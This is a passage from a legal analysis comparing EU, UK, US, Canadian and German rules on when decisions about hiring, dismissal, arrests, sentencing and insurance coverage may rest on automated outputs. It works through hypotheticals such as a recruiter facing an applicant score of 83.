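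The adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, base the presumption on the reviewer having seen the score, whether or not they agreed with it. This removes the odd reference to agreement but widens the presumption. In the example above, the employer could point to disagreement in 18 percent of cases but would need other evidence for the rest. An employer might be tempted to have reviewers disagree occasionally just to put some disagreement on record.

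Still, one practical argument for the presumption is that the employer holds nearly all the evidence. A rejected applicant cannot know what a recruiter read or for how long. If the applicant had to prove that the score influenced the recruiter, the law would rarely apply to employers who denied it. An employer that finds it too hard to disprove influence can keep the score from the reviewer until after the decision, much as the Department for Work and Pensions hides its fraud rating from officials.

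The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, had the opposite concern about the draft rules. In joint comments filed in October, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the rules as a step forward but pointed to provisions that organisations could use to evade responsibility. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams made the same criticism at a public hearing. The criticism was of the draft in general, but it applies well to the rebuttal because much of the listed evidence describes the conditions in which a reviewer worked. An employer could write a policy that gives recruiters time and authority, file it, and still have recruiters who follow the score. A regulator would need records of individual decisions to tell whether that had happened.

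### A score of 83 and two minutes

Suppose a company uses software to score job applicants out of 100, and most of the people it shortlists score above 90. A recruiter opens an application, sees a score of 83, spends two minutes on the file and rejects the applicant. The company is large enough for California's regulations to apply. The table shows the likely result under three of the tests, first on these facts and then with one fact changed each time.

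| Change | GDPR: solely automated? | California: output substantially replaces the human? | Colorado: output materially influences the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Depends on what the recruiter did in the two minutes | Depends on the same thing | Presumed, and hard to rebut without a record |
| The software sends the rejection and nobody opens the file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The recruiter notices that the applicant lacks a required licence | No | No | Presumed, but probably rebuttable |
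| The recruiter spends 20 minutes, but may not accept anyone below 85 | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| The recruiter sees the score only after deciding | No | No | No, if the score then changes nothing |
| The software recommended an interview | Probably not | Depends on the recruiter's analysis | Presumed, but the disagreement helps to rebut it |
| The score counts for half and an interview for half | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
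| The software writes a summary and gives no score | Probably not | Depends on the recruiter's analysis | Probably not |

On the original facts, none of the tests depends on the two minutes alone. Two minutes may be enough to read a one-page CV for a warehouse job, but not to judge an architect's portfolio. If the recruiter only compared 83 with the other scores, the decision was in effect solely automated, even though a person made it. Colorado's older privacy rules, the Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules*, distinguish solely automated, "human reviewed" and "human involved" processing. "Human reviewed" covers cases like this one, where a person looks at the output but does not give it meaningful consideration. The rules do not protect job applicants, however.

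A real review can take very little time, as the example of the missing licence shows. The recruiter found a reason that did not come from the score and would have rejected the applicant even with a score of 95. In Colorado the company would still have to prove this, so a one-line note made at the time could matter more than an extra ten minutes with the file. Under the October draft, a hard cut-off also counted as evidence for the employer if the employer applied it consistently, and a licence requirement seems to qualify.

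When the recruiter has 20 minutes but cannot accept anyone below 85, the extra time cannot change the decision. Even after finding that the software had missed five years of relevant experience, the recruiter would have to reject the applicant. The company might reply that a human chose the number 85. Crenshaw similarly says that tools applying criteria people have set in advance exercise no discretion of their own. But choosing a threshold for everyone is different from considering one applicant, and the person who chose 85 knew nothing about this applicant.

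The table omits the tests in SB 947, which does not cover hiring, and the federal policy, which covers only government agencies. Applied here, the two tests would give different results for a score that counts for exactly half. Such a score does not *primarily* determine the result, but it is certainly *a principal basis* for it. At a weight of 10 percent, the score would probably meet neither test, but it could still be a non-trivial factor in Colorado, especially if it decided between two close candidates.

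It is unclear how California's test applies to the half-and-half case. The interviewers supply half of the total, but if a spreadsheet adds the two halves and nobody may change the sum, no one has analysed the output or had the authority to depart from it. A hiring manager who looked at both halves and could overrule the total would remove the uncertainty.

Most of these rules do not apply to a tool that produces a summary instead of a score, even though the summary may have just as much influence. SB 26-189 excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review, and it excludes summaries that contain no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. If the summary omits the applicant's most relevant job and the recruiter reads nothing else, the omission may be as decisive as a low score. A presumption might never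 arise in that situation, although the employer would have difficulty rebutting it.

Now suppose that the 83 came from an outside company that scores applicants for many employers and decides for itself how to do so. If recruiters nearly always reject people with scores like that, the score could itself be an automated decision under the GDPR, as in SCHUFA. The company would then need an exception under Article 22, even if some recruiters read the files carefully. Many software suppliers instead process data only on the employer's instructions. Then the employer is responsible for both the scoring and the rejection, and cannot shift that responsibility to the supplier.

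### People removed before anyone looks

In all but one version of the example, someone at least opened the file, but often nobody does. Suppose 500 people apply, a filter removes 400 of them, and a recruiter reads the remaining 100 files closely and invites five people to interview. The company can truthfully say that a human chose the interviewees, but the 400 rejections rested on the filter's output alone.

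In *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, Strydom (2026) argues that screening someone out is the same decision as rejecting them later, only less visible. Strydom, who advises employers in New Zealand, gives the example of an AI assistant that takes enquiries for a law firm. Someone calls 80 days after losing their job. Workers there generally have 90 days to raise a grievance with their employer. The assistant applies the firm's criteria, finds that the caller is "not a fit" and ends the enquiry. No lawyer hears about the call, and the time limit expires ten days later. The assistant made the most important legal judgement in the process for this caller, even though the firm may regard its work as administration.

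The same applies to a manager who approves a shortlist, since the manager sees only the names that the software kept. The manager may catch applicants whom the software wrongly accepted, but even a good review of the shortlist cannot correct wrongful rejections.

Tests of an output's weight give clear answers here when applied to each applicant separately. The output alone determined the result for the 400, so their rejection was solely automated under the GDPR. California's test gives the same result because no reviewer analysed anything about these applicants. An organisation can easily miss this if it describes its whole process as "AI-assisted, with human decisions".

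Colorado's Act covers the filter because it includes outputs that affect a decision by "constraining" it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) noted that the August draft presumed material influence when an output "constrains an option set". The presumption that Staney quotes from the adopted rules applies less clearly, because it concerns outputs that the organisation *reviews*, and nobody reviewed these. That should not matter much, since an applicant rejected by the software alone hardly needs a presumption to show that the software affected the outcome. Calling the filter "administrative routing" would not help the employer either, because the Act exempts routing only where it does not materially influence who gets access to the opportunity.

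Ranking is harder to classify than filtering. If the software sorts 500 applicants and the recruiter reads from the top until they find five good candidates, the software has not rejected anyone. The recruiter may stop at number 60 but could have continued. Yet the score alone put someone at number 300, and that person had no more chance than an applicant removed by a filter. The safer reading is that the decision about them rested on the output alone, because the recruiter's choice to stop had nothing to do with them. A court could still see the stopping point as a human decision.

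*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* distinguishes between being passed over in a single transaction, which it treats as not serious enough for Article 22, and an assessment that lowers a person's standing in a system and so limits their later opportunities. For example, a delivery rider loses little when an app doesn't pick them for one order, but may lose work for weeks if it moves them down the ranking. The paper also argues that a series of automated steps can trigger Article 22 through their combined effect on someone's livelihood, even if no single step would. The distinction works well for platforms but less well for job applicants, because being passed over even once for a permanent job can be serious.

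Even Colorado's wide test does not cover some filters that operate early in a process. SB 26-189 excludes advertising and search from its definition of a consequential decision, so it does not cover software that selects who sees a job advertisement. People who never learn of a vacancy cannot apply and have no rejection to challenge. The Act also excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention. Depending on how courts read that exclusion, the law might not cover a flag like Michigan's, even if it stopped someone's benefits.

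## Decisions that must not rest on an AI output alone

Most of these rules cover only certain decisions, so in some cases an organisation can follow an AI output without checking it and break no rule. Lawmakers identify the covered decisions in different ways. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. California and Maryland have named particular kinds of decision, such as dismissal and arrest. Canada's federal government makes departments fill in a questionnaire about each system, and the score determines whether a person must make the final decision.

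All of these methods have weaknesses. A test based on effects covers situations that nobody foresaw, but an employer may not know whether cutting a driver's bonus is serious enough to meet the test until a court rules. A list of fields is easier to apply but misses decisions outside those fields. A score can take many features of a system into account, but it depends on how the department answers the questions.

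### Dismissal and discipline

In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the US National Labor Relations Board that the company's system tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the system. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that about 300 full-time workers lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year at one Baltimore warehouse that employed around 2,500. Neither of Amazon's statements shows how often supervisors intervened.

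California's SB 947 addresses this kind of system. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025, objecting that it required notices about "even the most innocuous tools", and signed SB 947 almost a year later. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the state's union federation sponsored the bill and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and potential penalties.

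From July 2027, the Act will bar employers from relying "solely on an ADS" (in the text CalMatters reproduces) to discipline or dismiss someone. An ADS, or automated decision system, is software that issues a score, classification, recommendation or other simplified output to assist or replace human discretion, and materially affects people. An employer who relies *primarily* on an output must have a human corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it for the decision.

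The reviewer may also rely on "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output", which weakens the duty considerably. Suppose a system recommends dismissing a warehouse worker whose scanner was idle for 50 minutes. The reviewer opens the scanner log, sees 50 idle minutes and confirms the recommendation. The log does not record that the conveyor belt had broken down. A reviewer who phoned the supervisor would have found the output misleading, and the employer could not have used it. But the Act does not require the reviewer to phone anyone or hear from the employee. An earlier draft required "an independent investigation", but legislators removed those words.

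An employer who relied primarily on a system must send the employee a separate notice in plain language along with the decision. The notice must state that:

- the employer relied primarily on an automated system;
- a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output;
- the employee can contact a named person for more information, and can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used;
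- the employer may not retaliate against an employee who uses these rights.

The notice arrives too late for the employee to correct an error before losing the job. It also provides less information than legislators first proposed, since earlier drafts entitled workers to a copy of their last 12 months of data.

Legislators dropped a provision that would have let workers sue for damages, so employees depend on the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to enforce the Act and its $500 penalty. Once either shows that an employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently by mistake, while the rest of the Act refers to discipline and termination. An employer might argue that the burden of proof does not shift in a dismissal case,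 although a court could easily conclude that legislators meant it to.

SB 947 covers both public and private employers. A union can waive it in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. Some federally regulated aircraft and defence work is exempt. The final version protects only employees, though earlier drafts also covered independent contractors, including people who find work through a platform.

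### Face matches and arrests

Several laws treat a face recognition match as a lead and not as proof, because a search can return innocent people. The software compares a picture, often a still from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the people who look most similar. It may return someone even when the culprit is not in the database. At a hypothetical error rate of one wrong match per million pairs of faces, a search of five million driving licence photos would return about five innocent people.

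Detroit's police adopted a rule in 2024 limiting how they use face recognition matches, to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested after a false match. Franklin Observer's *After a Bad Start in Boston in 2013* reports that the police can no longer apply for an arrest warrant based solely on face recognition results. They also cannot go straight from a match to asking a witness to identify the suspect.

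The same article counts 15 states that had a law on police face recognition at the start of 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* sorted the 15 by strength in 2024 and found that seven had several substantial limits, such as a warrant requirement or a restriction to serious crimes, six had one such limit, and two banned face recognition only in combination with police body cameras.

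Maryland is among the strictest states on police use of facial recognition. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024), in force since October 2024, a match may not be "the sole basis to establish probable cause or the positive identification of an individual". Probable cause is the level of suspicion that US police need for an arrest. Police may search only for suspects in listed crimes, most of them serious, and may not use the technology to identify people in real time. A trained person must independently verify a match before anyone uses it in an investigation. Prosecutors may introduce a match to obtain a warrant or at a preliminary hearing, but not at trial.

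In Maryland, police who have verified a facial recognition match also need "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification". If that evidence must establish probable cause by itself, the match adds nothing to the case for a warrant and is useful only as a lead. On a looser reading, a match and some weaker evidence could together establish probable cause. The first reading fits the grammar better, but it makes the permission to use a match to establish probable cause nearly pointless.

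It is also unclear what counts as independent evidence. Detectives often follow a match by showing a witness a line-up that includes the suspect's photo. The software chose that person because they resemble the culprit, so an honest witness may pick them for the same reason. ACLU of Maryland's *MSP Developing Model Statewide Facial Recognition Policy* argues that a match and a line-up are not enough for probable cause. Maryland forbids officers from telling the witness beforehand that software identified the suspect. This removes one source of pressure on the witness, but the suspect still resembles the culprit. A phone record that places the suspect near the scene would be much better evidence, because it does not depend on the suspect's face.

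The EU's AI Act has similar rules for remote biometric identification, the identification of people at a distance, usually without their active involvement. Police may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output of such a system, whether it works live or on recordings. Once the high-risk rules apply, a deployer also may not act on an identification under Article 14(5) unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

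Two people who check separately should catch more mistakes than one, if the second does not simply trust the first. But if they compare the same two pictures of two very similar people, both may confirm a false match in good faith. Maryland's requirement for other evidence deals with that problem better. The two-person requirement in Article 14(5) also has a wide exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where a false match can do the most damage. It can be lifted there if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

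### Predicting crime and passing sentence

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act is stricter because it bans a kind of system outright. Since February 2025 nobody in the EU may sell or use an AI system to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. The examples of such characteristics in the Act's preamble include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

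"Solely" has a different meaning in Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act than in Article 22 of the GDPR. A decision can fall outside Article 22 if a human properly examines the case, whereas the ban in Article 5(1)(d) depends on what the prediction is based on. If software uses a man's debts and postcode to predict that he will commit burglary, the system remains unlawful even if an experienced officer spends an hour reviewing the prediction. The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity, such as a fingerprint at the scene. A long list of personal characteristics would not qualify.

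The ban covers predictions about individuals, so software that forecasts which streets will have burglaries is generally outside it. The word "solely" also allows systems that combine a profile with a few facts about past conduct. A developer could try to avoid the ban by adding a minor fact, such as an old police contact. Courts could prevent this by requiring that fact to have a real effect on the prediction, as they have done with token human review.

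American courts allow predictions about offenders, including in sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's record and answers to questions. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The trial judge mentioned his high risk score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process because the developer kept its method secret, the score described groups rather than him, and the tool took gender into account.

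The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores:

- A judge may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
- A score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can safely remain in the community under supervision.
- The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.
- The report that contains the score must warn the judge about its weaknesses, including the secrecy of the method, its reliance on group data and studies suggesting that it rates minority offenders as riskier than they are.

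A judge may still consider a score when setting conditions of supervision or diverting a low-risk offender from prison. The second use is hard to reconcile with the first limit. If a judge diverts people with low scores and imprisons otherwise similar people with high ones, the score has determined who goes to prison, even if the judge mentions it only when diverting someone.

The requirement to give independent reasons is also easier to meet than it looks. Judges can nearly always point to the offence and the criminal record, and nobody can tell from those reasons what the sentence would have been without the score. The trial judge in *Loomis* later said he would have imposed the same sentence anyway, and the higher court accepted this. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts and is much more permissive than the French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying even partly on a profile.

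### Treatment that an insurer refuses to cover

Health insurers in the United States often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets them use AI in these reviews, but the software may not "deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

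SB 1120 is more demanding than SB 947 in two respects. First, the reviewer must be competent to judge the treatment in question, so an eye doctor might not qualify to refuse heart surgery, whereas under SB 947 a manager with no special knowledge can corroborate a dismissal. Second, SB 1120 specifies what the reviewer must consider, while SB 947 lets the reviewer choose from a list that includes the system's own data. SB 1120 also requires the tool to take account of the patient's own circumstances where they are relevant, and forbids basing its result solely on data about a group.

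The ban on software covers denials, delays and modifications, so insurers seem free to automate approvals. The statute's next sentence is broader and reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician. An insurer would presumably answer that the law aims to protect patients from refusals, and few patients would complain about a quick approval. SB 1120 applies to health plans and insurers that California regulates. Many patients do not benefit because their employers fund their own health plans, which federal law largely shields from state insurance rules.

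California has since extended the idea to other professional work. Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) describes new laws that let clinicians use their own judgement when AI tools are involved in patient care, and that bar lawyers from handing core work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. The rule for lawyers is unusual because it reserves a task for humans, rather than a decision about a person.

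### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal departments must assess each automated system and assign it one of four levels before they use it to make or support an administrative decision. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are usually reversible and brief. Level II decisions have effects that are likely to be reversible and short-term. Level III decisions have a high impact that can be difficult to reverse, and Level IV decisions have a very high impact that is often irreversible.

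Under Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system may decide by itself at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and "the final decision must be made by a human". The deputy head of the department must approve a Level III system before it operates, and a Level IV system needs the approval of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a draft revision from November 2024, kept the requirement that a human make the final decision and added a duty to record when people override the system. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

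A department cannot avoid the directive by having an officer sign each decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers partial automation, including cases in which an officer makes the final decision. This prevents most disputes over "solely" and "materially influence", because the assessment determines the level of human involvement and applies whatever that level is.

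The levels come from a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

| Subject of the questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Data | 55 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 |
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| Type of decision | 8 |

Level III begins at 51 percent of the maximum score, or about 86 points. The questions on impact and type of decision are worth only 60 points together, or 36 percent, so a system with the worst possible answers on both would still be at Level II if it scored nothing elsewhere. No real system is likely to score zero on everything else, but the seriousness of a decision cannot trigger the human requirement by itself. The remaining points have to come from sensitive data or a complicated algorithm.

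Another 41 questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If the answers earn at least 80 percent of the available points, the department deducts 15 percent from its risk score. Suppose a system scores 95 points, or 56 percent, which puts it at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 81 points, or 48 percent, which puts it at Level II, so the department no longer needs a human to make the final decision. Some of the measures that earn this deduction, such as a proper appeal process, protect the person affected, but others, such as a privacy assessment, do not make a wrongful refusal less likely.

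The guidance also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know how to answer a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards but not for questions about risk, where a department that has not found out how its system affects people gets a lower risk score than one that has. Departments must publish their final results, so outsiders can at least see and question the answers.

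### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

Under the US government's rules for its own agencies, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. The director of the Office of Management and Budget set out this test in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). According to National Law Review, agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact before and during use, train staff, put safeguards in place so that people can intervene, and offer remedies or appeals to those affected.

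None of these duties reserves the decision for a person. A federal agency could in principle let a high-impact system decide individual cases if staff could intervene and people could appeal. Canada's directive would require a human to make the final decision where a comparable system is at Level III. The American policy is also wider in scope, because an output can be *a* principal basis for a decision even when a human contributed a great deal to it.

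Agencies decide which of their AI uses count as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That is plausible for software that checks whether an application is complete, but less so for a score that sorts thousands of applicants, since those near the bottom may never receive any other evaluation.

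Individual departments can set stricter rules. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security adopted a directive that barred using a face match as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement action. But a department can drop such a rule whenever it chooses. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the department's revised AI directive lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including a ban on a particular use. A department that can exempt itself from its own directive faces no check comparable to the one in Maryland, where a court can exclude evidence that police obtained in breach of the state's face recognition law.

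### Whether these decisions have anything in common

These rules may share a principle. The most obvious candidates are how severe the decision is, whether it can be reversed, how much discretion it involves and how weak the person affected is. The table compares these candidates with the decisions that the rules reserve.

| Decision | Severe? | Hard to reverse? | Requires discretion? | Is the person in a weak position? |
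|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline or dismissal | Dismissal is, but a written warning may not be | Sometimes | Usually | Yes |
| Arrest after a face match | Yes | Yes, for the time spent in custody | Not on the question of identity | Yes |
| Refusal to cover treatment | Often | Yes, if the patient's health declines | Yes, medical judgement | Yes |
| Prison sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canadian decision at Level III or IV | Yes | Usually | Not necessarily | Usually, but it may be a business |

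Severity fits best, but it does not explain exactly which decisions the laws cover. SB 947 covers a written warning but not the rejection of a job applicant, who may lose far more. Politics probably explains part of the difference. Unions sponsored SB 947, and they represent people who already have jobs. The state's medical association sponsored SB 1120, which keeps medical decisions with its members' profession. This does not make either law wrong, but it does mean that which decisions are reserved depends partly on who organised to have them included.

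Irreversibility is a good reason for requiring review *before* a decision takes effect. An appeal can restore a benefit payment, but it cannot undo a month in jail or the spread of a cancer. Only Canada makes reversibility an explicit part of its test, as one consideration among many. Irreversibility explains SB 947 less well because an employer can reinstate a dismissed worker, although a worker who has missed rent in the meantime may not consider the harm undone.

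Sentencing and medical necessity decisions call for human discretion because people can reasonably disagree about the right answer. Whether the man in the picture is the man in custody has only one correct answer, and face recognition laws require other evidence because the software can get it wrong. If face recognition became almost perfect, the argument for requiring other evidence would weaken, but the argument for having people decide sentences and medical necessity would remain.

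The person affected is nearly always weaker than the organisation that decides, so weakness is a poor guide to which decisions to reserve for a human. Few people would require a human to decide whether an online shop refunds a customer, though the customer is weaker than the shop. Weakness also does not fit well with the legislature's removal of platform workers classed as contractors from SB 947, since these workers can lose their income overnight and usually have no union.

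Most of these rules apply when an organisation uses its power against someone. SB 1120 restricts software that refuses treatment. SB 947 covers dismissal but not promotion, and Maryland's police need no extra evidence to drop a suspect whom the software failed to match. The European Commission made the same distinction for bank loans in 1992. Canada's directive is the main exception, because its levels apply to a whole system, including the approvals. Limiting rules to adverse decisions has a drawback, because a wrong decision in one person's favour can hurt another, such as the victim of a suspect whom the police released too readily.

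The rules differ more in what they require in addition to the output. A face match requires other evidence, because looking again at two similar faces cannot show who was at the scene. A refusal of treatment requires a qualified clinician to consider the patient's circumstances. SB 947 requires neither new evidence nor special expertise, so an employer can comply by having a reviewer confirm the system's conclusion from the system's own data. Under SB 947, the worker in the scanner example could lose the job without anyone learning about the broken conveyor belt.

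## When the law allows a decision without a human, and the rights that follow

Few of these laws ban automated decisions completely. Article 22 of the GDPR has three exceptions. The UK has largely reversed the rule and now permits most solely automated decisions if the organisation offers certain safeguards. German public authorities may fully automate a decision only where a law permits it and the decision requires no discretion or judgement. Where the law allows an automated decision, the person affected usually has a right to some combination of notice, an explanation, a chance to respond and human review on request.

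### The three exceptions in Article 22

Under Article 22(2), a solely automated decision with serious effects is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The organisation has to show that one of these applies.

The contract exception depends on the word "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities read it narrowly in guidelines they first adopted in October 2017 (Rijo). Automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work, even if automation is cheaper. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to filter out irrelevant ones. An employer with 500 applications would struggle to make that argument, because one recruiter spending five minutes on each could read them all in about 42 hours.

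The second exception lets the EU or a member state authorise automated decisions by law. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as possible uses. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, so an agency could hardly rely on a general power to pay benefits that doesn't mention automation. In the SCHUFA case, the EU Court added that such a law must also respect the GDPR's basic principles and its rules on when anyone may process personal data, so a parliament cannot make credit scoring lawful merely by declaring it so.

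Article 22(3) guarantees human intervention when an automated decision relies on a contract or on consent, but not when it relies on a law. Someone refused a loan by a bank's software can therefore insist on human intervention, while someone refused a benefit by an agency's software has whatever safeguards the statute provides. National law will usually offer an appeal, though it may take months.

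Explicit consent requires a clear statement from the person, who must have a free choice and can withdraw consent later. Consent given to an employer or a public authority is rarely free, because people fear the consequences of refusing. A lender could use this exception if it offered applicants a real choice, such as between an instant automated answer and a human answer in two days on the same terms. If the human answer took six weeks, few applicants would feel free to choose it.

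Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special categories. These include information about health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. If the decision uses such data, the organisation needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Necessity for a contract is not enough, so a life insurer cannot let software refuse people based on their medical history just because it has to decide whether to offer them a policy.

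The EU Court of Justice held in Case C-184/20 in 2022 that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal facts such as a person's religion or health only indirectly. Bank statements used in a credit model may include payments to a church or a pharmacy. Read literally, the ruling could bring many credit models under Article 22(4), but it is unclear how far courts would go.

### The proposal to loosen the contract exception

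On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The proposal would have replaced people's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a rule on when an organisation "may" make one. It kept the same three exceptions, but the contract exception would have applied even if a human could have made the decision.

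*Beyond Simplification*, a paper by the European digital rights network EDRi, objected that the proposal turned a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. This objection seems overstated, because the proposal allowed automated decisions only in the three listed cases. EDRi's objection to the new contract exception is stronger. A lender always has to decide whether to lend, so the decision is always necessary for the contract. If it doesn't matter whether a human could have made that decision, the word "necessary" excludes very little. EDRi warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services.

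Still, the Commission was right to notice a problem with the existing wording. A human could in principle make almost any decision about a contract. If that possibility always ruled out automation, the exception would almost never apply, which is presumably not what the legislators intended when they wrote it in 2016.

EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in March that the member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, had dropped the amendment from their first compromise text. In April they brought it back in a milder form. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the second compromise, says that the new version preserves the prohibition and the individual's right. The three exceptions stay as they are, and the clarification about contracts moves to a recital, a numbered paragraph in the law's preamble.

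A recital in the Council of the EU's draft *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026) states that the possibility of a human decision "does not prevent the controller" from automating it. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. If several automated methods are equally effective, the controller should use the less intrusive one, but this comparison does not include a decision made by a human.

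A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret vague words such as "necessary". The move from an article to a recital may therefore change little in practice. A bank that wanted to automate its refusals would cite the recital, and a court would need a good reason to ignore it.

EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The May draft predates that agreement, so it shows the governments' direction but not necessarily their final wording. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and the European Parliament should settle its own in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the proposal has drawn more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament. The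 Council and Parliament cannot begin negotiations until Parliament has a position. For now, organisations must follow Article 22 as the EU adopted it in 2016.

### Britain's general permission

On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced Article 22 of its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines solely automated decisions and significant decisions. Article 22B restricts the use of sensitive data, and Article 22C lists the safeguards. Article 22D lets ministers change some of the details by regulation, including what counts as meaningful human involvement.

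The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says in draft guidance on the new position that an organisation may make such decisions, subject to two restrictions (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026).

The first restriction applies to decisions based "entirely or partly" on sensitive data. The organisation must have the person's explicit consent. Without it, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and one of the UK's listed substantial public interest conditions must also apply. A decision made using a model with 30 ordinary inputs and one about health would fall under this restriction. British and EU law therefore remain fairly close on decisions that use sensitive data.

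The second restriction is that an organisation may not use a "recognised legitimate interest" as its legal ground for processing the data. This is a purpose that legislators have approved in advance, and the organisation does not have to weigh it against the person's interests. The organisation may still rely on an ordinary legitimate interest, which does require that weighing.

This is a large change for private companies. Suppose a British employer's software rejects 400 of 500 job applicants before a recruiter sees any of the applications. The employer can argue that it has a legitimate interest in sorting applications quickly, and that the applicants' interests do not outweigh it. If that argument succeeds, the 400 rejections are lawful as long as the employer provides the safeguards and uses no sensitive data. An EU employer would have to show that the filter was necessary for a contract,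 which is much harder with only 500 applications.

The ICO also puts some automation outside the rules. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, the software that rejects the others only applies a choice a human has already made. In contrast, a lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history, ratings and behaviour is making a decision. Many systems fall between these examples. The draft says that applying a rule a human has set is not enough to count as a decision, but a system that adds up points for income and length of employment can both apply a fixed rule and evaluate a person.

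Some automated decisions are serious for one person and trivial for another. A frozen bank account may only inconvenience someone with savings elsewhere but leave another person unable to pay rent. Unless an organisation can reliably tell the two groups apart, the ICO wants it to offer the safeguards to everyone.

### Germany's rule for public authorities

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority fully automate an administrative act only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An administrative act is an authority's binding ruling in an individual case, such as granting or refusing a permit.

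Discretion concerns what the authority does once the facts are clear. If a statute says that an authority *may* withdraw a licence after a violation, an official has to consider whether withdrawal is appropriate, and the authority cannot leave this to software. A margin of judgement concerns whether the conditions for a decision are met. Examiners have such a margin when they mark an oral exam, because courts will not fully re-mark it. There is neither discretion nor a margin of judgement if a statute says that everyone over 18 with an address in a certain district must receive a permit.

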